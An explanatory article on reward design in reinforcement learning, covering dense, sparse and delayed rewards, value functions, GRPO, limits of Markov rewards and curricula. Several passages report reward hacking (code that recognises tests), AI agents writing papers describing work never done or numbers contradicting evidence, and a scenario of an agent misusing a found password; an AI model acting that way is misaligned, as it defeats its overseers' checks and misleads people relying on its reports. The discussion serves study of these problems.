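# Reward design in reinforcement learning: dense rewards, sparse rewards and the limits of learned reward models

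## What a reward is, and when it is dense, sparse or delayed

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. The system acts, a scoring rule returns a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The reward only rates what the system did, so nobody needs to know the right action in advance. In supervised learning, by contrast, each training example comes with its correct answer. Engineers have used reinforcement learning to train programs that play backgammon and Go, robot controllers, and more recently the language models behind chat assistants.

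Reward design means deciding what to score, how often to score it, and who or what does the scoring. A score that comes only at the end of a long task can leave the system with almost nothing to learn from. Adding scores during the task helps, but each one could also reward the wrong thing.

### A corridor of five cells

In a simple example, a system moves along a row of five cells, numbered 0 to 4. It starts in cell 0 and at each step moves one cell left or right (a left move in cell 0 leaves it where it is). Entering cell 4 gives a reward of 1 and ends the attempt. Every other move gives a reward of 0.

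The state is the cell the system occupies, and the actions are the two moves. The policy is the rule for choosing a move in each cell. It can be a fixed plan, such as "always move right", or a set of probabilities, such as a coin toss. In modern systems, a neural network computes the probabilities. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one attempt.

The training algorithm tries to raise the return, the sum of the rewards in a trajectory. Designers often discount it, so that a reward counts for less the later it comes. With a discount of 0.9, each step of waiting multiplies a reward by 0.9. An agent that goes straight from cell 0 to cell 4 collects rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1, for a return of 0.9³ = 0.729. A trajectory that wastes two moves on a detour has a return of 0.9⁵ = 0.590. Both trajectories earn the same reward, so only the discount favours the faster one.

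The value function gives, for each state, the return to expect from there on. It depends on the policy:

| Cell | Reward for stepping right | Value under "always right" | Value under a coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.729 | 0.275 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.336 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.472 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.712 |

The advantage of an action is how much better it does than the policy's average from the same state. For the coin-tossing policy in cell 2, that average is 0.472. A step right leads to cell 3, which is worth 0.9 × 0.712 = 0.641 from cell 2. The advantage is therefore +0.169 for a step right and −0.169 for a step left, even though both moves give a reward of 0.

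### How training uses the reward

Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, start from the formula behind policy-gradient methods, the family that dominates language-model training:

∇J(θ) = E[ R(τ) · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

Here θ stands for the policy's adjustable numbers, J for its expected return, τ for a trajectory and π for the probability of each action. The algorithm runs the policy, records some trajectories, and makes every action in a trajectory more likely in proportion to that trajectory's return. This is crude, because a pointless detour gets the same credit as the move that reached the goal. Working out which actions led to a later reward is called the credit assignment problem. One improvement is to credit each action only with the rewards that came after it, which makes the update less noisy without changing its average.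 Another is to replace the return with the advantage. A popular method avoids the need for a value function by sampling several attempts at the same task, subtracting the group's mean score from each score, and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If all the attempts score the same, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update.

Trainers often subtract a penalty from the reward when a policy strays from the one they started with. They measure the straying by KL divergence, which is the average, over the actions the new policy takes, of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one. Suppose training in the corridor starts from a coin toss and ends with a policy that steps right 90% of the time. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 per step. For "always right" it is 0.69. It is also 0.69 for "always left", which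 never reaches the goal, because KL divergence measures only how far a policy has moved, not whether it has improved.

### How often, how soon, and where

A dense reward, in the full sense, can be computed in any state, or at nearly every step, and is informative there. A sparse reward is zero or uninformative except in a few states, often only the last. A delayed reward becomes known only some time after the actions that led to it. In everyday use, "dense versus sparse" conflates how often a reward can be computed, how informative it is and how soon it becomes known, and common examples differ on these three properties.

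| Reward | How often is it informative? | How soon does it arrive? | Where can anyone compute it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 otherwise | Once a game | After the last move | Finished games only |
| Minus the distance to a goal | Nearly every step | At once | Any state where both positions are known |
| Mountain Car: −1 per step until the goal | Never, until an attempt succeeds | The number at once, the information at the end | Every state |
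| Test suite: 1 if a program passes every test | Only when some attempts pass and others fail | When the program is finished | Programs complete enough to run |

*Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) writes the reward in chess as a function of the board, with 0 for every position that is neither won nor lost. The reward therefore has a value in mid-game, but that 0 is a placeholder and is the same whether the player is a queen up or a queen down.

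Mountain Car is a test problem from 1990 in which an underpowered car sits in a valley and has to reach a flag on the right-hand hill. The engine is too weak to climb directly, so the car must first back up the opposite slope to gain speed. In Gymnasium's *Mountain Car*, a version from a widely used library of such problems, the reward is −1 at every step and an attempt lasts at most 200 steps. Every failure totals −200, whether the car sat still or nearly reached the flag. The learner gets a reward at every step but can't tell from it which way to drive. A reward based on distance to the flag would give feedback on direction, but it would also penalize the car for backing up, which the solution requires.

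Researchers call a reward sparse even when it includes a constant penalty at each step. *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the term for a reward of −1 per step plus 100 for turning a crystal to a target orientation. Training with this reward was slower than with one that graded each turn, but it reached the same final performance.

For programs graded by test suites, "dense" has yet another meaning. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) compares full reward for passing every test ("sparse") with reward in proportion to the tests passed ("dense"). The dense reward distinguishes between more attempts, but both rewards come only after the program is finished, and a half-written program that will not run earns nothing under either.

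*Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025) defines reward density as the share of possible transitions that give more than the base reward, and argues that sparsity alone is a poor guide to difficulty. For example, in the corridor, one of the eight possible moves is rewarded, wherever the system starts. But a policy that picks each move by coin toss needs 20 steps on average to reach the goal from cell 0 and only 8 from cell 3, and a policy that always steps left never reaches it.

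How often a reward is informative depends on the policy as well as the rule that assigns the reward. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained a video model on puzzles using only a pass-or-fail score. Over 1,000 training steps, its success rate rose from 66.1% to 72.9% on mazes, but only from 2.4% to 2.5% on FlowFree, a harder puzzle. The low starting rate may help explain the difference. Suppose a trainer compares eight attempts at each puzzle, all with the same chance of success. At a 2.4% success rate, all eight fail 82% of the time, and the comparison gives no training signal. At 66.1%, all eight get the same score less than 4% of the time.

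Two tasks can also give rewards equally often and still differ in what the reward depends on. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) examines three tasks with equally rare rewards, in which the same exploration bonus had quite different effects on how network designs compared. In one of them, MysteryPath, the agent must remember a path to succeed, but the reward does not depend on the path, so the agent is never scored directly on its memory.

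Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, found that rare rewards slowed learning more than delayed ones in a model simple enough to solve on paper. An agent chooses a velocity at each of several steps and scores well only if it finishes near a target. They call the smallness of the target spatial sparsity and the wait for the score temporal sparsity, and either can occur without the other. Learning time grew exponentially with the number of spatial dimensions. It also grew steeply with the starting error. By their formula, starting four effective target-widths away instead of three makes learning take more than ten times as long. Adding time steps had no such effect. The wait only produced a later phase in which the agent, already hitting the target, straightened its route.

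This result is good evidence that rare success is an obstacle in its own right, but weaker evidence that delay does little harm. The derivation averages over so many attempts that the updates have no noise. In practice, noise is much of the harm from delay, because a single late score is used to update many actions. The agent also chooses all its velocities at the start and never has to react to anything along the way.

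### The same terms for language models

The terms used for the corridor also apply to a language model. The state is the prompt plus the text so far. An action is the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, and the policy is the model's probability for each possible token. A complete response is a trajectory. In Shen and colleagues' description, the discount is usually 1 because every response ends. The final token receives the score for the whole response, and earlier tokens receive only the KL penalty. The reward for a thousand-token response is therefore about as delayed as it can be.

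Outcome supervision scores the final result, while process supervision scores the intermediate steps. Either can use direct evaluation, in which a person, a program or a measurement checks the actual behaviour or result. A verifier is a program or procedure that makes this check and returns a score. Rewards from such a check, such as a test suite or a comparison with a known answer, are called "verifiable rewards". When no program can do the scoring, trainers use human feedback. People cannot read every response that training produces, so developers usually train a learned reward model on a sample of human judgements and use it to score the rest. How far the reward model can be trusted depends partly on coverage, the extent to which the judged sample includes the kinds of response that appear later.

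Whether a reward is verifiable or learned is independent of whether it scores the process or the outcome. A proof checker can verify a derivation line by line, which provides a verifiable reward for the process, while a learned model can give one score to a finished essay. A process reward model is a learned model that scores steps.

### Reward and value

In the corridor table, the reward is zero in three out of four cells, but the value columns have a useful number in every cell. A value function is defined in every state, however sparse the reward. This partly solves the problem of sparse rewards, because training can use value to credit a move before the reward arrives.

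We could calculate the corridor's value function with algebra because we knew both the layout and the policy, but a real system has to learn its value function from the returns it sees. If its estimates start at zero and no attempt has yet reached cell 4, they stay at zero and give no more guidance than the reward. The estimates also go out of date as the policy changes.

Language-model training often uses separate networks for the reward model and the critic, which is the learned value function. The reward model scores a complete response and stays fixed while the policy trains. The critic estimates from a partial response how much reward is still to come, and it is updated throughout training.

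The line between dense and sparse rewards can blur, because an ordinary reward model outputs a score after every token, but only the final score may be informative. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) tested whether the earlier scores could identify the better of two responses. Given only the first half of each response, standard reward models picked the better one 48% to 60% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Given the whole responses, they were right 84% to 94% of the time.

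Nikulkov then added training terms that pull each intermediate score towards the final one. Accuracy on half-responses rose to as much as 88.9%. In one example, the retrained model's score fell sharply at the token where a list of Fibonacci numbers had 10 instead of 8. The retrained model is, in effect, a value function. It estimates how the response will turn out rather than how good the fragment is, so a clumsy opening should get a high value if the policy usually goes on to produce a good response.

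### What the designers want and what they score

The true objective is what the designers want, whether or not anything measures it. The proxy reward is the score that training uses in its place. The two are the same in chess, but they differ when the reward comes from a test suite, because the designers want a working program and the tests check only some of what that involves. A policy is reward hacking when it raises the proxy in ways that do not serve the true objective, for instance by writing code that recognises the tests. Overoptimisation is training so long or hard on a proxy that performance on the true objective starts to fall.

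Denser scoring does not by itself close that gap. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* compares proportional and all-or-nothing test scores. It reports that hacking took hold slightly later under the proportional score, though the difference was not statistically significant, and ended up about as common.

A proxy can also go wrong by treating value as reward. Van Roy gives an example with three states: a waiting state with a reward of 0, a halfway state with a reward of −1, and a goal with a large reward. Suppose the goal's reward is 20 and the system spends an average of 100 steps in the waiting state before each trip. The best policy keeps making the trip, for an average reward of about 0.19 per step. Now suppose a designer scores the halfway state at +1 because it leads to the goal. Under this proxy, making the trips averages about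 0.21 per step, while staying in the halfway state for ever averages 1. A policy that maximises the proxy therefore stays there, at a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible result.

The same thing has happened with a learned reward. Van Roy recounts an experiment in which researchers trained a reward model on people's choices between short clips of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player must climb a ladder on the way to a key. The policy trained on that reward climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there.

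## Working out where the wanted result can be checked

In *Montezuma's Revenge*, it is easy to see whether the player has the key, but much harder to say what a position halfway up the ladder is worth. Designers can spot such difficulties before training by asking, for each property they want, who or what can assess it, in which states, how much effort or money that takes, and how long the result is delayed.

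How easily a result can be checked matters because training needs many scores. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei claims that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Wei considers checking easy when answers are objectively right or wrong, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, and the score closely tracks real quality and ranks answers instead of only passing or failing them. The "law" is a generalisation from the history of deep learning, and nobody has measured the proportion.

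### Five kinds of property

Some properties can be checked in any state. A sensor can measure a robot's speed, and a program can compute its distance from a doorway, many times a second and with almost no computation. Designers can base a dense reward on such properties without guessing what will happen later. Often, though, these properties are not quite what the designers want, as with distance to the flag in Mountain Car.

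Other results, such as a written answer or a win in a game, can be checked only at the end. The check itself may be easy. *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) gives the examples of running a program, putting a proof through Lean (software that checks formal proofs), and opening a web address to see whether it is real. These checks can be narrower than they look, since a working link might lead to a page that does not support the claim. Once someone has written an answer key or a test suite, marking a new answer takes a moment.

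A forecast of next year's inflation can be checked only later, and so can a medical treatment. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) point out in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. Training has usually finished by the time the result is known. Forecasters can instead train a model on questions about events that have already happened, provided it has not read about them, but no such record exists for a new drug.

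Designers can check whether a system will take something forbidden only when it has the chance to. Suppose an agent comes across an unprotected password in one task out of 10,000. About 90% of the time, a sample of 1,000 ordinary tasks will include no such case, and a clean record on that sample can't distinguish an agent that would always use the password from one that never would. Designers can plant passwords and reward the agent based on what it does with them, but this helps with real passwords only if the agent treats real and planted ones the same way.

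The remaining properties need a judge who sees or knows more than the one available. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, an essay about how hard checking is in general, predicts that close research into almost any household object, from the keyboard to the refrigerator, would turn up flaws that the buyer never noticed and would have paid to avoid. Manufacturers have little reason to fix such flaws. The prediction is a hunch, but the same mechanism applies to rewards, because training gives the model no incentive to improve what the judge overlooks.

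A better judge may exist but take too long to score enough work for training. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked researchers to grade AI-written papers on questions they had spent months working on themselves. The grading took days, so the study covered only two papers. A thousand scores is a small number for reinforcement learning, but at two days a review, they would take one expert about eight working years. Researchers disagree about whether a learned model can substitute for a direct check that comes too late, too rarely or only from a better judge.

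### A coding agent

Most real tasks mix these kinds. Suppose a company wants a coding agent that passes tests, writes readable code, causes no later faults and reports its failures.

| Wanted property | Where is it checkable? | Who or what checks it, and at what cost? | What reward does it permit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the tests | Only at the end, once the program runs | A test suite, for seconds or minutes of computing | A verifiable reward on every attempt |
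| Leaves readable code | Layout in any state; clarity only by a judge who knows the project | A style checker, almost free; a programmer, for several minutes | A small dense reward for layout; human ratings of a sample, which a reward model can extend |
| Causes no later faults | Only later, after weeks or months of use | Users who hit the fault and engineers who trace it to a change | None in time for most training runs; a proxy, such as extra hidden tests |
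| Reports its failures | Only when the occasion arises, and only by a judge who sees what the agent did | A person or program that compares the report with the log | A reward on attempts with a known failure, including planted ones |

Only the tests give a complete score on every attempt with little effort. But training on them alone doesn't reward the other three properties and may worsen them, for instance when a hasty patch passes sooner than a clean one.

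Agents do make false reports. *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) had nine frontier agents each write 15 papers following up research directions supplied by scientists at US national laboratories. None of the 135 papers met all of the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because the paper described work that the agent never did or gave numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence. Spotting such a contradiction requires access to the records, but much less expertise than judging the science.

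A reward for honest reporting must also account for lies the checker misses. Suppose an attempt that admits failure scores 0, a false claim of success scores 1 if it goes undetected, and a detected one scores −c. If the checker catches a share p of false claims, lying scores higher on average than admitting failure whenever c is less than (1 − p)/p. When the checker catches half of them, any penalty above 1 is enough to deter lying. When it catches a tenth, the penalty has to exceed 9, and an honest agent that is wrongly accused receives this larger penalty too. The catch rate depends heavily on how much of the agent's work the checker sees.

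### Whether any reward can express the task

Even with a perfect judge, the usual form of reward may be unable to describe the task. Reinforcement learning normally uses a Markov reward, which depends on the current state and action (and sometimes the next state) but not on how the system reached that state. In 2004, the computer scientist Richard Sutton stated the reward hypothesis, which is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" comes down to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward.

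Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, proved that some tasks have no Markov reward. One of their examples has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are those that take a different action in each state. To see the difficulty, picture a system that goes through room A and then room B and presses a red or a blue button in each. The designer will accept red then blue, or blue then red. Write R(A, red) for the reward for pressing red in room A. Whatever the four rewards are:

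[R(A, red) + R(B, blue)] + [R(A, blue) + R(B, red)] = [R(A, red) + R(B, red)] + [R(A, blue) + R(B, blue)]

The left side is the total for the two acceptable plans, and the right side is the total for the two unacceptable ones. Both sides add the same four numbers, so the totals are equal and the acceptable plans cannot both score higher than the unacceptable ones.

The usual fix is to add some history to the state. If the state in room B includes the colour pressed in room A, the designer can give a reward of 1 for pressing the other colour. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) gives the example of a reward for bringing coffee only if someone asked for it earlier and has not yet had it. The state then needs only one extra item, which records whether a request is outstanding.

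Adding the entire history to the state would also work, but a system with two possible moves at each step already has over a million possible 20-step histories, and it would have to learn about each almost from scratch. A reward machine is a smaller memory, made of a few stages and rules for moving between them. In a mining example from *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025), the stages track whether the agent has found its equipment and then whether it has found gold or platinum. The agent receives a reward of 1 for gold or 1.1 for platinum, but only when it reaches the marketplace. Because the number of stages is fixed, a reward machine cannot keep an unlimited count of visits to a place, as *Reward Machines* (2020) notes. Language models have less need for added memory because their state already contains the whole text so far.

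The importance of the impossibility proof depends on what counts as expressing a task. A designer who only wants the two rooms to be different colours can reward red in room A and blue in room B and get a system that behaves correctly, although the reward scores the other acceptable plan, blue in A and red in B, as a failure. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, point out that for any single fixed policy, there is a Markov reward that makes it optimal. They prefer a stricter standard, under which the reward must rank all policies correctly. Training in a complex environment seldom finds the best policy, so the ranking of the other policies also matters.

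Abel and colleagues also give an efficient test for whether a reward can express a task. The algorithm compares the acceptable policies with policies that differ from them by one action, then looks for a reward that satisfies all the resulting constraints. When they tried it on random tasks in small environments, nearly every setting had some tasks that no reward could express. The test requires a full description of the environment, which designers rarely have. A task can also be expressible in each of two environments without any single reward working in both.

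In another of their examples, two policies differ only in how they act in a state the system never reaches. They produce identical trajectories, so no reward can distinguish them. For the same reason, a designer who cares what an agent would do with a password it never finds cannot express that preference through reward.

### What the reward hypothesis requires

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), Bowling, Martin and colleagues work out which goals a Markov reward can express. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, or between gambles over histories. They prove that a Markov reward, with a discount that may vary from step to step, can match those preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms.

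Four of the axioms come from standard expected-utility theory:

- Completeness: the designer can compare any two options, even if only to call them equal.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing both options with the same third option, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

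The fifth axiom, which is new, requires that putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the gap in value between them by a factor from 0 to 1 that depends only on that step. Such a factor can shrink or close the gap but can't reverse it. The two rooms break this axiom because blue is the better choice in room B if the agent chose red in room A, but the worse choice if it chose blue. Goals that satisfy only the other four axioms still have a reward, but it may depend on the whole history.

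Bowling and colleagues' result therefore means that the reward hypothesis is true of some goals and false of others, including some ordinary ones. Suppose a delivery firm wants speed, subject to an average safety score of at least 0. Plan A has speed 1 and safety 0, while plan B has speed 3 and safety −1, so the firm prefers A. If the firm mixes each plan half and half with plan C, which has speed 0 and safety 2, the mixture with A has speed 0.5 and safety 1, and the mixture with B has speed 1.5 and safety 0.5. Both mixtures meet the safety limit, so the firm now prefers the faster mixture with B, and this reversal violates independence.

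The coding agent's designers might similarly want it never to hide a failure and, subject to that, to pass as many tests as possible. Skalse and Abate prove that, outside degenerate cases, no Markov reward can express a strict priority of one reward over another. It can only give each a weight. Adding up the scores in the table therefore means that some number of passed tests makes up for a hidden failure, whether or not the designers intended that.

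Skalse and Abate also consider goals about what a system could do, such as always being able to return to its starting state. In a known environment, designers can list the states from which the system can't return and penalise them. They would have to make a new list for each environment, because no single reward captures the goal in every environment.

### Verifiable and open-ended tasks

A task can have a reward that is good in theory but hard to compute in practice. Kapoor and two colleagues see "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones. They point to a study by Kirgis and colleagues, which all three also worked on.

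In that study, agents running Claude Opus 4.8 received the central question of an unpublished paper, along with six days and $3,000 of model use. They did all the engineering without human help, but the original researchers scored the resulting papers 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with over half of the model budget unspent. A rerun of one task with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own coding tool reproduced nearly all the same failures.

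This is good evidence of a gap, though the graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have favoured their own approach. It is weak evidence that the gap is growing, because it covers only two papers at one date, and newer models have replaced both of those tested. The agents also responded poorly to the criticism they did get. Their AI reviewers never recommended acceptance and raised many of the faults that the human graders later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

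Some tasks with a clear score are also hard. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which agents had to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. Experiments could measure the gain directly, but the best attempts achieved only 15% of the human authors' improvement. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents at OpenAI succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models), even though tests can check at least part of that code.

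## Training on a sparse reward alone

The simplest way to use a check on the final result is to reward only that result. This works when the check is reliable and easy to run, and when the policy already succeeds on some attempts and fails on others. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company DeepSeek trained a language model to reason by scoring its final answers. The company left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine, and did little large-scale training on software engineering because each evaluation takes too long.

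Training on a sparse reward alone requires the policy to succeed occasionally, which is often the hardest condition to meet. In a corridor of 21 cells where one wrong move ends the attempt, a policy that chooses between two moves at random must make 20 correct moves in a row to reach the far end. This happens on average once in 1,048,576 attempts. All the other attempts score 0, so the policy does not change until the first success.

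### Comparing attempts at the same task

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the popular method of comparing several attempts at the same task, under the name Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The alternative, a critic, is usually about as large as the policy and is hard to make accurate at every token when only the last token has a score. For G attempts with scores r₁ to r_G, the advantage of attempt i is:

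Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Suppose two of eight attempts are right and score 1, while the rest score 0. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Subtracting the mean from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right attempt an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong attempt an advantage of −0.58. If only one attempt is right, its advantage is +2.65 and each of the others has an advantage of −0.38. Every token in an attempt receives that attempt's advantage, including the tokens in false starts.

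If all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, every score equals the mean and every advantage is 0. The standard deviation is also 0, so programs usually add a tiny number to it to avoid dividing by zero. The rewards then have no effect on the update, though a KL penalty may still pull the policy back towards its starting point.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that when attempts are scored only as right or wrong, the update for a question goes in the direction that favours the right attempts over the wrong ones, and the standard deviation of the scores sets its size. With k right answers out of G attempts, the standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G. That is 0.5 for an even split, 0.33 for one success in eight, and 0 when all attempts are right or all are wrong.

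Some trainers don't divide by the standard deviation, which squares this factor. A group with one success in eight then counts 44% as much as an even split, instead of 66%. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the division favours questions on which the attempts nearly all agree, but that without it, training gives less weight to hard questions that the model has only just begun to solve.

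If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that a group contains both successes and failures is 1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ:

| Success rate per attempt | 8 attempts | 16 attempts | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4% | 8% | 27% |
| 3.5% | 25% | 43% | 90% |
| 20% | 83% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 95% | 34% | 56% | 96% |

At a success rate of 0.5%, only about one in 25 groups of eight attempts is useful for training the policy. At 3.5%, about one in four is. Each gain in the success rate makes useful groups more common, so progress can accelerate. It slows again once the policy gets nearly everything right.

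Bay and Yearick applied the formula to 215,608 maths problems with measured success rates and found that 44% of groups of eight attempts would be unanimous. Larger groups help but take more computation. For a question the model gets right half the time, 11 attempts give 95% of the average update that an unlimited group would give. For a question it gets right 5% of the time, reaching the same share takes 69 attempts.

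Even in a mixed group, each answer gets only one score. Jang (2026) points out in *AlphaGo Podcast Errata* that treating each token as a separate action does not help if the only reward comes at the end, because the reward still to come is the same at every token. In the worst case, the noise in the update grows with the square of the answer's length, since every pair of tokens can add to it. Good scores for individual tokens would reduce the noise, but helpfulness and passing tests are usually properties of the whole answer or program.

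### A target sentence and a competition problem

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi et al., 2026) tested how much the starting success rate matters by changing it directly. In the simplest task, a model had to produce a film quotation about a box of chocolates word for word. The sparse reward was 1, minus a deduction for extra text, if the response contained the quotation, and 0 otherwise.

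Each model had three versions: the original, a "primed" copy first trained on examples of which a fifth contained the quotation, and a "suppressed" copy first trained to avoid it. The table gives the share of 10,000 responses that contained the quotation before and after training on the sparse reward.

| Model | Original, before | Original, after | Primed, before | Primed, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
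| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | 28.75% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 14.04% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.96% | 92.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 42.8% | 100.0% |

All the suppressed copies started and ended at 0%. The largest model, Qwen3-8B, also stayed at 0% in its original form, so its size did not compensate for the lack of successes. Qwen2-7B made no visible progress for about 40 training steps and then improved quickly, as one would expect if each success makes the next useful group more likely. Qwen3-1.7B rose from 0.48% to 10%, a twentyfold improvement, and might have improved further with longer training, although Clay and colleagues describe it as having failed entirely.

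The next experiment used a dense reward based on edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn the response into the quotation. Qwen3-1.7B reached 48.8%, Qwen2-1.5B reached 7.0%, and Qwen3-8B remained at 0%. The primed copy of Qwen3-1.7B did worse with this reward than with the sparse one, probably because a nearly correct response scored almost as well as an exact one.

The other task was a single problem from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition with whole-number answers. The problem is to count the pairs of integers (x, y) from −100 to 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The left side factorises into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y). Setting the first factor to zero gives 67 pairs, and setting the second to zero gives 51. Both counts include (0, 0), so the answer is 117.

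For this problem, the dense reward gave partial credit for five milestones, from setting up a valid method to removing the double-counted pair. Another language model judged the milestones. Later milestones earned more, so that the model would not settle for the easy ones. The five together were worth 0.6, the near-miss answer of 118 was also worth 0.6, and the right answer was worth 1. The reward deducted points for repeating steps and for omitting the required answer format.

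| Version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Before training | After sparse reward | After dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| Primed with the answer | 26.6% | 85.9% | 86.7% |
| Suppressed | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each rate comes from 128 attempts. The original model got about 5 right before training, 13 after training on the sparse reward and 118 after training on the dense one. Chance could explain much of the improvement with the sparse reward, but not with the dense one.

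Both dense rewards still came only once, after the complete response, so they helped by giving different scores to different failures. The suppressed model's average reward climbed to about 0.6, the score for completing every milestone without answering 117, even though it never gave the right answer.

Clay and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently dense and accurate reward can teach behaviour that a model almost never produces. Their results support this for models that initially produced the target 0.5% or 3.9% of the time, but models that started at 0% never produced it with either kind of reward. The maths result comes from a single problem, used for both training and testing. Someone also had to know the solution to write the milestones, so designers would not have such a list for an open problem.

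Sparse training took one model from 3.5% to 99.9% on the quotation but another from 3.9% to only 10.2% on the maths problem. The chance of a mixed group is almost the same at those two starting rates, so the starting rate cannot fully explain the difference either. The length of the answer may account for some of it, because a successful derivation contains many tokens that had nothing to do with its success, whereas almost every word of a successful quotation is one the model should repeat.

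Rising scores don't necessarily show that a model is learning from its reward. Clay and colleagues rewarded models at random, and a Qwen model specialised in maths still improved on maths tests when it trained on a narrow set of maths prompts, probably because the updates reinforced the answers it already gave most often. When it trained on 10,000 varied prompts, it barely improved on one maths test and got worse on another. OLMo 3, which lacked the same head start in maths, fell from 86% to about 32% on a test of school maths when it trained on 100 maths prompts.

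### Reaching the first success

Designers have several ways to make success more common without changing what counts as success. One is to start the system near the goal. In the 21-cell corridor, a coin-tossing policy that starts one cell from the end succeeds half the time. Once it has learned that move, the trainer can start it two cells away, where it again succeeds about half the time, and so on back to the beginning. Training then takes twenty easy stages instead of a search through a million attempts. But the trainer must be able to start the system in any chosen state and must know which states are close to the goal. For a maths problem, the equivalent is to supply the first part of a correct solution, so the trainer must already have one.

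A curriculum uses easier tasks instead of easier starting points. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, gave a small language model a list of connections in a star-shaped network and asked for the path from the centre to a named endpoint. With ten branches of ten nodes each, the model never succeeded, and ordinary sparse-reward training and three more elaborate methods all failed. Two of the elaborate methods scored each step by how it changed the chance of success, which stays at zero when every continuation fails. All four methods worked on a three-branch version that the model could already solve about 20% of the time.

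Adding an equal number of problems with five branches of five nodes enabled the model to solve the hard task, with no change to the reward or the algorithm. Other easy problems did not help. When the extra problems had only two branches, the model learned to look at two branches and stop. When the branches were only two nodes long, it learned to look up the answer directly in the list. A curriculum therefore depends on the easy tasks requiring the same skill as the hard one, and designers may only discover whether they do by trying them. The experiments used one small model and one artificial puzzle, so they provide little evidence about how easily designers could find a suitable curriculum for, say, research mathematics.

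Demonstrations are often the most direct help, if someone or something can already do the task. In Clay and colleagues' primed models, for example, a little practice on the quotation raised Qwen2-1.5B from 0.31% to 7.96%, and the sparse reward then raised it to 92.5%. Demonstrations can also replace reinforcement learning in a smaller model. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter model on answers written by its much larger DeepSeek-R1, and the smaller model scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME. The same kind of model scored 47.0% after large-scale reinforcement learning alone. A later project, listed in *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), used reinforcement learning to reach 60.4% from the same starting model, so better training methods closed part of the gap. But demonstrations can also pass on the demonstrator's habits and blind spots.

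Hindsight relabelling lets a policy learn something from failed attempts. If a robot tries to push a block to point A and pushes it to point B, the trainer can store the attempt as a successful push to B. Similarly, a model that traces a valid path to the wrong endpoint in the star-shaped network has solved the problem for the endpoint it reached. The method requires a policy that takes the goal as an input, a checker that can score other goals, and a training algorithm that can learn from attempts made while pursuing a different goal. It also assumes that reaching one goal helps the policy learn to reach another. It does not help much in chess, because a lost game does not achieve any other useful goal.

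Exploration bonuses add a temporary reward for reaching unfamiliar states. A common bonus is 1/√n on the nth visit to a state, which falls from 1 on the first visit to 0.1 on the hundredth, so the true reward eventually outweighs the bonus. For this to work, the designer must be able to tell when two states are the same, and unfamiliar states must lie on the way to the goal. Simple novelty is a poor guide for language models because a string of random words is always unfamiliar, as is a screen of random noise.

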